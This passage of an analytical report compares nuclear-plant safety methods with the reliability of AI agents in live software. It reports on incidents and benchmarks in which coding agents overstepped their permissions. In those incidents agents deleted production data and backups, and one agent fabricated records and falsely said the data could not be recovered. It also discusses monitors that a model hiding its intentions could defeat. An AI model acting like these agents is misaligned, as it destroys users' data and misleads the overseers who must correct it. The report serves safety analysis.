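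The result depends on how much skill the operators lose. Simulator training can preserve some of it, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Her argument explains the 737 MAX better than it explains Knight Capital, where engineers worked on their own software every day and still misunderstood it. The argument is not specific to AI, since she was writing about industrial plants with conventional controls.

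### AI agents as first responders

The operators Bainbridge described still had the job of diagnosing unusual faults. Some software companies could now give that job to AI agents too. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea. Many companies now keep engineers on call to respond to alerts at any hour. Tane wants agents to respond first, investigate, fix what they can and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected.

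In terms of the race, this would cut the time to notice and understand a fault, because an agent can start at once while an engineer is still waking up. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, expects agents to repair many incidents successfully. He worries about the rare one in which an agent does not recognise that it is out of its depth:

1. The agent has permission to change the live system without asking anyone.
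2. It misunderstands a complex fault, and its attempted repair makes things worse.
3. It keeps trying, and people join only after several failed attempts.
4. They now have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and the agent's behaviour. They may even have to stop the agent from undoing their own repairs.

Hochstein bases part of this on Ashby's law from control theory, which holds that a controller must be at least as varied as the situations it has to deal with. Agents' varied behavior makes them useful for handling many kinds of failure, but also hard to predict. As evidence of their unpredictability, he cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents pursued a goal by means no reasonable colleague would have chosen.

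His scenario is a forecast, although AI agents with such permissions have already damaged live systems. People can also make an incident worse, as Knight's engineers did. A fair comparison would measure how often agents and people each do this and how quickly others can undo the damage.

Both men could be right. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year and its engineers take 30 minutes to fix each one, for a total of 30,000 minutes of disruption. The company then starts using an agent, which fixes 700 of the incidents in 5 minutes each. It hands another 290 to engineers after 5 minutes, so each of those takes 35 minutes in total. It makes the remaining 10 worse. The first two groups add up to 13,650 minutes, so the agent reduces total disruption unless the 10 bad incidents average more than about 27 hours. If they average 20 hours, the company has less disruption overall but also 10 very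 long outages that it did not have before.

The agent's permissions affect that result. A company could restrict the agent to changes it can reverse, limit the number of attempts, or suspend the agent as soon as a person joins. Each restriction would also prevent some successful repairs, so it would reduce the speed that Tane wants.

### How well agents repair failures

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 90 simulated failures in running software. The agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the failures and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and the model. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The highest repair rate exceeds the highest diagnosis rate, so the agent with the highest repair rate probably fixed some failures without correctly explaining them. Such repairs are risky if they remove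 only the symptoms and leave the fault in place.

Results differed by up to 40% depending on the kind of failure. The agents were good at faults in the applications themselves but much weaker on some others, such as faults in the hardware or operating system. When several things had failed at once, they tended to find part of the explanation and stop there. The test also includes a self-sustaining failure, in which programs give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, so a brief overload sets off a flood of repeated requests that continues after the overload has passed. If agents are weakest on combined failures, a good average score is weak evidence that they can handle the incidents most likely to grow.

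A stricter test appeared in autumn 2026. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, planted faults in working copies of an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service. Agents had an hour to repair each one while simulated users kept sending requests. To pass, a repair had to meet two conditions:

- The service had to recover and stay healthy for three minutes under fresh traffic.
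- The repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault, without damaging protected data or changing anything outside the agent's remit.

The best combination of model and software passed 64.3% of the time. Failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that broke something else. The 20 tasks targeted weaknesses in leading models, so the figure probably understates how well agents would handle everyday incidents. Every task involved a real fault, so the test can't measure how often an agent would interfere with a healthy system after a false alarm.

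Fu and colleagues did not test human engineers, but they cite other work that bears on Hochstein's worry:

| Study cited by Fu and colleagues | Finding |
|---|---|
| DBA-Bench, on live databases | Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems, the best automated method 17.9% |
| R2Act, on recovery after a correct diagnosis | Agents still chose an invalid action in 39.5% to 62.0% of incidents |
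| Ji and colleagues, on vague instructions | Coding agents went beyond their permitted actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs |

The database result is the only direct comparison with people, and people did much better. However, it covers one kind of software, and a newer model might do considerably better. The R2Act result undermines the hopeful assumption that an agent which understands a fault will also know how to fix it safely. The third finding matters because instructions during a real emergency are often vague.

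#### Whether agents notice their own failed repairs

An agent that makes a bad repair can still limit the damage if it notices. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts. If it recognised every failure and tried once more with the same chance of success, it would succeed 84% of the time. If it recognised only half, it would succeed 72% of the time. This assumes that the first attempt did no lasting damage, which Hochstein doubts.

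In the experiments described earlier, language models were poor at correcting their reasoning without outside evidence, though models that reasoned at length were less easily misled by their own past errors. Incident response should make correction easier, because the agent can check error rates and response times after each change, but agents still sometimes stop too early. Fu and colleagues' categories of failed runs include declaring the job finished while the planted fault was still in place, and making a repair that worked at first but did not last.

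Outside evidence is only as reliable as the check that produces it. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8% of the program corrections accepted by SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, failed the original developers' tests. The equivalent in a live system is a health check that passes while customers still can't place orders. An agent that relied on such a check would close the incident, and the fault would go unnoticed again.

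Diagnoses have a similar weakness. On Cloud-OpsBench, another test that Fu and colleagues cite, agents named the right cause with an accuracy of 0.76 but scored only 0.38 on whether the evidence they had gathered supported it. An engineer who joins late can't easily tell a well-founded diagnosis from a lucky guess, which weakens Tane's promise that the person will receive the evidence already assembled.

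### How fast AI-mediated failures spread

Whether a fault is stopped in time also depends on how fast it spreads. In their August 2026 review of critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues write that failures spread through physical connections over hours, which gives operators time to respond, while failures that pass through AI may spread at the speed of automation. They present this as plausible, based on the sparse evidence mentioned earlier.

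However, the contrast is mainly between physical and software connections, and conventional software spreads faults just as quickly. Knight's servers made about 1,500 trades a second, and share prices fell so fast in the 2010 collapse that an automatic five-second halt made a difference. Physical systems can also fail quickly. The last stage of the 2003 blackout took about seven minutes. An agent built on a language model may even be slower than the program it replaces. Agents in Incident-Arena took an average of 68 steps per task, and a trading program can place thousands of orders in the time an agent needs for one step.

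AI may delay the response to a fault more than it speeds up the fault itself. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on a corrupted document and recommends an unsafe but reasonable-looking action. The operator, who is tired, accepts it, and other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment. None of this has to happen at machine speed. In the AI Village, an error about a nonexistent contact list likewise persisted through four days of corrections.

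To compare AI-powered and conventional systems properly, operators would need to record when each fault began, when someone noticed it and when it stopped spreading. Companies often publish these times for their largest failures, as Amazon did, but seldom for small faults caught early. Without data on those small faults, researchers can't calculate how likely a fault is to escalate.

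## How nuclear plants keep faults small, and what carries over to AI

Nuclear power is one of the few industries that keep good records of small faults and estimate how likely each was to grow. Meltdowns are too rare for its engineers to learn enough from them alone. The engineers try to stop faults early, calculate what would happen if a fault were not stopped, and study near misses. AI developers have begun to borrow some of these methods, though critics doubt that all of them suit software.

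### Five levels of defence

*Defence in depth* means using several barriers, each meant to hold when another fails. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, date its introduction to nuclear safety to the 1960s and early 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international safety standards, first described five levels of defence in 1988, according to Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, summarises them:

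1. Prevent departures from normal operation.
2. Detect and control any departures that occur.
3. Use safety systems and procedures to prevent damage to the reactor core.
4. Limit the consequences of an accident.
5. Limit the harm from any radiation that escapes.

Suppose the first level fails because poor maintenance causes a cooling pump to slow down. The control system should detect this and reduce the reactor's power. If it doesn't, emergency pumps should start. If they fail too and the core melts, a thick concrete building should contain the radioactive material. If the building leaks, the authorities should evacuate the area.

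The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes defence in depth as overlapping provisions that compensate for a failure or correct it. Its later guide, *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants*, adds that no single error or failure at one level should propagate to the next. The guide's 2024 revision includes procedures, staff training and safety culture among the provisions, as well as machines.

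The number of levels matters less than whether they are independent. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) notes that some agencies count only two, prevention and mitigation. It also describes a 1961 accident in which a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, which left a single low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion. Because the same accident defeated three of the mechanisms, the four were in effect only two independent barriers.

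### The single-failure rule

Nuclear designers must also show that no single failure can disable a *safety function*, such as shutting down the reactor or cooling its core. If one pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs at least two, and a third if staff may take one out of service for repairs while the reactor is running.

The rule counts everything that follows from the first failure as part of that failure. Two pumps connected to one switchboard would break the rule, because a fault in the switchboard would stop both. The cellar pump that shared a circuit with a garden lamp would break it too. The rule guards directly against cascades because designers have to trace each fault through the wiring, pipes and controls to see what else it disables.

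The rule does not depend on how likely a failure is. Two pumps that each fail 10% of the time would satisfy it, although both would fail together 1% of the time even if their failures were independent. A single pump that fails once in 10,000 attempts would violate it. The rule also doesn't cover two unrelated failures at once, such as the shut valves and the stuck valve at Three Mile Island.

IAEA course material (2024) lists single failures among the considerations for a plant's *design basis*, the set of conditions the plant must be able to handle. The agency also asks designers to consider more extreme conditions, including some with a melted core. Nuclear regulators therefore combine fixed rules with estimates of probability.

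### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with a fault and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It then needs its emergency generators, and 1 time in 1,000 none of them starts. When that happens, staff have a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and they are too late 5% of the time.

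| What happens after the plant loses outside power | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The generators start | 0.03 × 0.999 | about 0.03 |
| The generators fail, but staff restore power in time | 0.03 × 0.001 × 0.95 | 0.0000285 |
| The generators fail and staff are too late | 0.03 × 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.0000015 |

The frequency in the last row is 1.5 in a million per year, or once in about 670,000 years at a single plant. Across 400 such plants, it would be about once in 1,700 years. The escalation probability for a loss of outside power is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000.

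A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction. Analysts start with a failure, such as "no generator starts", and look for combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose the plant has two generators and each independently fails to start 2% of the time. Both then fail 0.04% of the time. If they share a fuel tank, and contaminated fuel stops both another 0.06% of the time, the total is 0.1%, the 1 in 1,000 used in the event tree. The fault tree also shows that a second fuel tank would help more than a third generator.

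Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes into account what has already happened. The 5% must be the chance that staff are too late *given that* the outside supply and the generators have failed. If a storm has knocked out the power lines and blocked the roads, that chance could be far higher than on an ordinary day.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors that were running shut down automatically and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the generators and several backup batteries. Without power, staff could not keep the reactors cool, and three cores melted.

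In the example, multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities doesn't work for a flood that defeats every barrier. If such a flood comes once in 10,000 years, it causes core damage 0.0001 times a year, about 67 times the figure of 1.5 in a million. If it comes once in 1,000 years, the rate is about 670 times that figure. An analyst who estimated every generator's reliability perfectly would still be wrong by that much, because the flood was missing from the tree.

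Ee and colleagues cite an earlier investigation, which concluded that the owner should have waterproofed some of the equipment or moved it to higher ground. Either measure would have made the existing barriers more independent without adding another barrier. After the accident, the IAEA revised its design requirements, and IAEA (2016) explained how to apply them.

Veneau and colleagues, who worked for the French electricity company EDF, think Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. This is reasonable if the plant failed because its owner applied the principle badly. But the principle is difficult to test if people credit it when barriers hold and don't fault it when barriers fail together. Fukushima does show that the number of barriers is a poor measure of safety, and that an event tree can give a precise result while omitting the most important cause.

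### Learning from near misses

One way to check an event tree is to compare its middle branches with what happens in real plants. A *precursor* is an event that could have led to a serious accident if something else had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has searched plants' reports for precursors since 1979. For each event, NRC analysts take what failed as given and estimate the chance that the remaining barriers would also have failed. They count the event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in a million.

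In the example above, an outage in which the generators fail but staff restore power in time is a precursor with a 5% chance of core damage. Four hundred plants running for ten years should have about 0.12 such events in total. If they report three, the tree has probably underestimated the danger by a factor of about 25, and the industry learns this without a meltdown. Precursor studies therefore give an estimate of how close ordinary faults come to disaster, which is missing for most of the systems in this report.

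The estimate helps only if people act on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they discovered the open valve in time. Nobody clearly warned the operators of Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later.

### Reactors that damp their own power rises

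A reactor's physics can also limit a fault without any equipment starting. In most power reactors, water carries away heat and slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split the atoms. If the power rises, the water gets hotter and less dense or starts to boil, so it slows fewer neutrons. Fewer atoms then split, and the power falls.

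The reactor at Chernobyl used graphite to slow its neutrons. Its cooling water affected the reaction mainly by absorbing some of them. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing them, so the power rose, which produced more steam. Other effects partly offset this at full power, but not at low power.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running reactor 4 at low power for a test, with nearly all the control rods pulled out. As the pumps slowed down, more of the water turned to steam. The operators then pressed the button that drives in all the rods to stop the reaction. But the rods had graphite sections at their ends, which at first raised the power at the bottom of the core. The rods needed nearly 20 seconds to go all the way in, but the power surged within a few seconds and destroyed the reactor.

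The formula for the average size of a cascade, 1/(1 − λ), also describes how the two designs differ. Suppose each 1% rise in power causes a further change of g% through its effect on the water, so that g takes the place of λ. If g is −0.5, a 1% disturbance settles at about 0.67%. If g is +0.5, it grows to 2%. If g is 1 or more, the power keeps rising until something else stops it. Real reactors are more complicated, but the sign of g largely determines whether operators have time to correct a mistake.

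### What happens when the methods are applied to AI

Each method has an approximate counterpart for AI-powered systems:

| Nuclear method | Possible counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent levels of defence | Checks of different kinds, such as permissions, fixed limits and human approval | An AI model that checks another may have the same blind spots |
| Single-failure rule | A design in which no one model output can cause a large harm | An agent with broad access can do too many things to check one by one |
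| Event and fault trees | Written scenarios with estimated probabilities | The list of scenarios is incomplete and there is little data |
| Precursor study | Records of harmful actions that a barrier blocked | Each new model may fail in new ways |
| Physics that damps a power rise | Limits on speed or volume, and automatic halts | People can remove these limits or set them wrongly |

The simplest measures to borrow are limits on how much one fault can affect. A company can give an agent access to a copy of a database instead of the original, or cap the amount it can spend in a day. Neither measure requires anyone to predict how the agent will go wrong. But they are less reliable than a reactor's physics, because a cap works only while it is switched on. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but it had no effect because no control enforced it.

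The single-failure rule is useful for AI too, if designers count failures properly. If copies of the same model write a program, review it and approve its release, they should count as a single part. A fixed test or a human reviewer with enough time would count as a separate part.

#### How likely software is to fail

The methods that rely on probabilities are harder to transfer to AI. Ee and colleagues cite the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that methods for estimating how often hardware fails do not suit software. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure by testing many similar parts, but software failures are *systematic*, meaning they come from mistakes in the system's design.

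A pump might fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, for various reasons. A booking program that can't handle 29 February fails every time it processes that date and never on any other. A million successful tests with March dates would not reveal the fault. The program's failure rate therefore depends on how people use it, and can jump when that use changes.

Khlaaf's objection is strong, but much of it applies to conventional software too. Ee and colleagues also say that hardware behaves predictably and that software often does not. This is misleading for the many conventional programs that always give the same output for the same input. Trained models are harder still to assess, because engineers can't check them line by line.

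Frequent replacement of AI models makes their reliability harder to establish. If a model completes 10,000 tasks without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. When the developer releases a new model, part of that evidence no longer applies. Nuclear plants, by contrast, use a few well-understood designs, as Ee and colleagues note, so experience with one reactor is useful for others for decades.

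AI developers have the advantage that they can run the same model thousands of times in a simulation and restart it after each failure, which nobody can do with a reactor. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Equipment such as pumps can't do this, so safety engineers have little experience with the problem.

#### Incomplete lists

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, take up the problem of unknown scenarios. Conventional risk analysis defines the total yearly risk as

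R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

where f is how often each adverse event occurs in a year and c is how much harm it does. An event that nobody has thought of contributes nothing to the sum, however harmful it is. Gutfraind and Bier consider the method impractical for systems built on language models, because these are too new and complex for anyone to list the events, and attackers adapt to whatever the list covers.

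They propose more than 100 strategies, drawn from other fields, that don't require probabilities. Examples include safety margins, several filters of different kinds, staged release, and handing control to a person when something unusual happens. In an earlier study, reviewers applied the catalogue to a language-model system that sometimes invented facts. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. The project's engineers had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests that the catalogue gives engineers useful ideas, but the reviewers didn't measure whether those ideas reduce harm.

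Nuclear engineers also left an important event out of their calculations for Fukushima. Their lists of possible failures are incomplete, but probably much closer to complete than the lists for AI. Reactor accidents typically follow a standard pattern: the core melts, then radioactive material spreads. AI is used for many different purposes, so its failures have no such common pattern.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, are more hopeful about numbers. They recommend building detailed scenarios first and then estimating each step, while allowing for the ways in which steps depend on each other. One method they describe is in effect a short event tree:

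chance of harm = chance that a dangerous capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm

Suppose experts put these at 50%, 2% and 10%. Multiplying them gives 1 in 1,000. If other experts put the middle figure anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the result ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. That hundredfold range is too wide to decide whether a system meets a strict limit, but researchers can use it to see which estimate they most need to improve.

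Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers find such guarantees hard to give because they train their models instead of designing them part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, developers can give fixed guarantees only about the ordinary software and hardware around a model.

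#### Attackers

Unlike earthquakes, attackers look for weak points. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently. A random harmful request gets past all three 1 time in 1,000. An attacker who tries 1,000 different requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. That chance is higher if the attacker can learn something about the filters from each refusal.

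Partly for this reason, Ee and colleagues recommend cybersecurity as a better model than nuclear safety. Cybersecurity practitioners also deal with systems that change quickly and about 20,000 newly disclosed weaknesses in common software each year. But cybersecurity has a worse record than nuclear safety of keeping faults small. Ee and colleagues describe the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders used a software supplier's update process to reach 18,000 organisations.

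Nuclear plants also have to keep out intruders, and defence in depth is less suited to this than to handling accidents. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the layers of physical protection are not independent. Fences and locks only help to detect or delay an intruder, so however many a plant has, it still depends on guards to respond.

#### Is nuclear power a useful comparison?

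*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most of them deal with weapons, treaties and rivalry between countries. A smaller group deals with domestic safety regulation and is fairly optimistic. Its recommendations include requiring developers to show that risks stay below set limits, giving one outside body a clear duty to oversee them, and deciding in advance which incidents they must report.

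Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can help even where the fields differ. Critics object that AI is software, changes quickly, has many more uses than nuclear technology, and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison still supplies concepts, helps people avoid approaches that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

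Her reply is persuasive for policy ideas but less so for engineering methods. A historical comparison can prompt ideas even if it is inexact, but a failure probability is useful only if the assumptions behind it hold. Near-miss reporting needs few such assumptions, so it carries over well to AI. AI agents even have an advantage over reactor operators, because software can record every action an agent takes. An event tree with precise probabilities needs many assumptions, most of which are untested for AI.

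### Digital controls and AI inside nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators face this comparison because plants have been replacing old electrical controls with software. Leveson, whom Ee and colleagues quote, wrote in 2020 that the nuclear industry had long been very conservative about new technology such as digital systems. It had used a few designs and built up experience with them, but was now adopting many more digital controls.

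Since 1993, the NRC has dealt with software largely by assuming that it fails. A company that wants to install a digital protection system must consider what would happen if one software fault disabled every copy of the system. If the plant would then lose a safety function, the company has to provide a different way to perform it that is unlikely to have the same fault. This could be a simple electrical circuit or, if an operator would have enough time to act, a manual control. The company can do this analysis without knowing the probability of the fault, so the approach avoids Khlaaf's objection.

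As Perrow warned, such a backup can add new risks. In 2023, the NRC agreed to let companies use risk estimates to justify other solutions. This gives companies more freedom but brings back some of the numbers the original policy avoided.

Nuclear regulators considering AI have paid most attention to how much a system decides for itself. The NRC's 2023 plan for AI sorts uses into levels, from software that gives a person information to machines that act without human involvement. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly advised companies to consider both a system's autonomy and the consequences if it fails. That year, the Diablo Canyon plant in California began using a language model to search its documents, a use that ranks low on both autonomy and consequences. The model can't open valves, though an engineer could still act on a wrong search result.

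The 1993 approach would work for an AI component with a narrow task. If a model predicts pump wear, a designer could assume it gives the worst possible answer and check that scheduled inspections would still catch a worn pump. The approach would be much harder to apply to a general agent with access to a company's email, code and servers, because nobody can say what its worst possible action would be.

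### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has to show that the system is safe, rather than others having to show that it is dangerous. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the safety cases proposed for advanced AI with older practice in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case was one way to do so.

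A simple safety case for an agent that issues refunds might claim that the agent can't cost the shop more than £1,000 a day. This depends on two smaller claims, that the payment system rejects any refund that would take the day's total over £1,000 and that the agent can't change that limit. The evidence would be tests of the payment system and a list of the agent's permissions. A reviewer would look for flaws in the argument, such as a way for the agent to ask another program to change the limit.

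Safety cases for advanced models would be far longer. Anthropic, which published outlines of several in 2024, estimated that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but hoped a safety case could support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Even a modest limit is hard to support. If an argument needs 20 independent claims to be true and developers are 99% confident in each, they can be only about 82% confident in the conclusion.

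Touzet and colleagues warn developers not to treat a safety case as a complete study of what could go wrong. The people who write one look for enough evidence to support a conclusion, so they may never explore a path to harm that the argument leaves out. They may also replace a claim they can't test with a similar one they can. Leveson has objected that people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She thinks they would get better results if they tried to show that the system was unsafe.

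Her objection applies to nuclear power too, but there an outside regulator examines the argument and can refuse a licence. A safety case that a company writes and approves alone is a weaker barrier, because the same commercial pressure can affect both steps.

### What AI developers had adopted by late 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies that 12 companies had published by August 2025. Most of the policies define *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. This resembles the nuclear practice of matching protection to the possible harm. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) had criticised such policies because the companies did not rigorously justify the numbers in them. She also thought the policies neglected catastrophes that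 arise from several models together or from long chains of indirect causes, the kinds of failure that event trees are meant to uncover.

The policies at first focused on the public release of models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also required safeguards during development, but only for models that reached its highest level, "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it required its strictest security for all work with its Astra models because it had determined that they might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Much of this work stayed paused until it met the new standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had tightened its controls after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests.

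On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI's growing complexity makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

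The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists the main recommendations:

- Clean the training data and stop rewarding models that cheat on their tasks.
- Measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits that block further training.
- Have models attack the *sandboxes*, the closed computer environments that hold them, to find gaps.
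- Store records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them.
- Monitor agents live, with alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the run.

Several of these measures have clear nuclear counterparts. Unalterable records make near misses easier to study, and an automatic pause resembles an emergency shutdown. The guidelines covered only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with models in use under Californian and European law. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted the training proposal would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would be a great improvement.

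By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to public release. The company calls its approach defence in depth and organises it in four layers. During training it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and after release it relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. It no longer gives advanced models live internet access in training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

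Research runs also have a fast stop. The company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. That is faster than most human responses, though Knight Capital would have lost about $6 million in that time. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program gives the command, so the total response time also depends on how quickly the monitors detect a problem.

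The layers are less independent than the physical barriers in a well-designed reactor. OpenAI's monitors work better when a model writes out its intentions as it reasons. A model that had learned to hide its intentions could defeat both its training and the monitoring, just as several training techniques can fail for the same reason. Cutting the internet connection is a more independent safeguard because it doesn't rely on the model's honesty. A very capable model might still find a way around it, which is presumably why OpenAI keeps attacking its own sandboxes.

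Outside scrutiny is still the largest difference from nuclear practice. OpenAI's own advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither is a regulator that can withhold a licence. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the industry's safety testing still took place inside the companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a shared standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's post in September.

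On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry agree on limits to how capable AI may become before developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind their rivals, as it said it had when it paused training in September. It suggested setting the limits with several tests, including *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity may help to compare models' abilities, but it doesn't measure how likely a model's mistakes are to get past the barriers around it.

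## What incidents and failure rates show about AI tools in live systems

Nuclear engineers can check their estimates against decades of reports on small faults. The public record on AI tools in live systems, meaning systems that customers and staff use, is much thinner. It consists mostly of news stories, company statements and social media posts about serious failures, and the people involved often disagree about how far AI was to blame.

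### Three deletions by AI agents

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a software product with a coding agent from Replit. He had written his main restrictions in capital letters, and the agent worked well enough for eight days. On the ninth day, it deleted 1,206 records about executives. The agent also created 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the lost data. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the case from a report in *Fortune*.

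The agent decided to delete the records, but it could do so only because it had access to them. Lemkin's restrictions were written instructions to the model, and nothing outside the model blocked a deletion. He could restore the data, though the agent's false answer might have kept him from trying. Huang thinks the agent created the fake records to cover up the damage. That is hard to establish, since a coding agent may also invent records as test data.

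In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system without anyone approving the steps. Customers use the system to explore what Amazon's services cost. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, the whole setup it runs in. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter. Three employees said that another of Amazon's AI tools, Q Developer, was involved in an earlier outage.

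Here too, the agent's decision and its access were separate problems. Amazon called the incident an access control problem because the engineer using Kiro had broader permissions than expected.

The fastest of the three losses happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that an agent had deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rental software company's systems were down for more than 30 hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026).

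The agent later wrote that it had found a mismatch in login credentials and had chosen to fix it without asking, and that it had violated every principle in its instructions. This account is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model generates explanations of its past actions the same way it generates any other text.

The deletion did so much damage because the same command also removed the backups, so the beta factor (β) for this kind of fault was close to 1. The backups might have protected PocketOS from a broken disk. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Crane, and others who discussed it thought user error might have played a part.

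### Whether a script or a person would have done the same

Amazon said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same issue. However, one senior Amazon employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", and several employees said the outages had reinforced their worries about automation that removes human oversight.

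Amazon is right that once a delete command reaches a live environment, the damage is the same whether an agent, a script or a person sent it. But the remark leaves open how often each of them would send such a command, which is what the employees were worried about.

Scripts can do enormous harm, as in Amazon's failure of October 2025, when ordinary clean-up code deleted a plan that was in use. But a script deletes an environment only if its author chose that solution and wrote it into the code, where a colleague can read it beforehand.

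A person could make the same choice as Kiro. Knight Capital's engineers, for example, made a repair that seemed sensible but spread their fault from one server to eight. But an engineer might hesitate before deleting something that customers were using, or ask a colleague. A person working through a series of commands also has more than nine seconds to notice a mistake, although a single wrong command can take effect at once, whoever issues it.

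The number of tasks may matter more than any of this. Suppose an agent and an engineer have the same access, and each mistakenly sends a destructive command in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. If the engineer does 1,000 tasks a year and the agent does 20,000, the engineer makes the mistake once in ten years and the agent makes it twice a year. If permissions block 90% of these commands and backups allow quick recovery from 95% of the rest, the agent causes a lasting loss 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century.

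After the December incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review and extra training in the use of its AI tools. Peer review can catch anyone's mistakes, but the extra training suggests the company saw a risk in how its staff used AI, which is mild evidence for the employees' view. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the matter, since it offers these tools to others and wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

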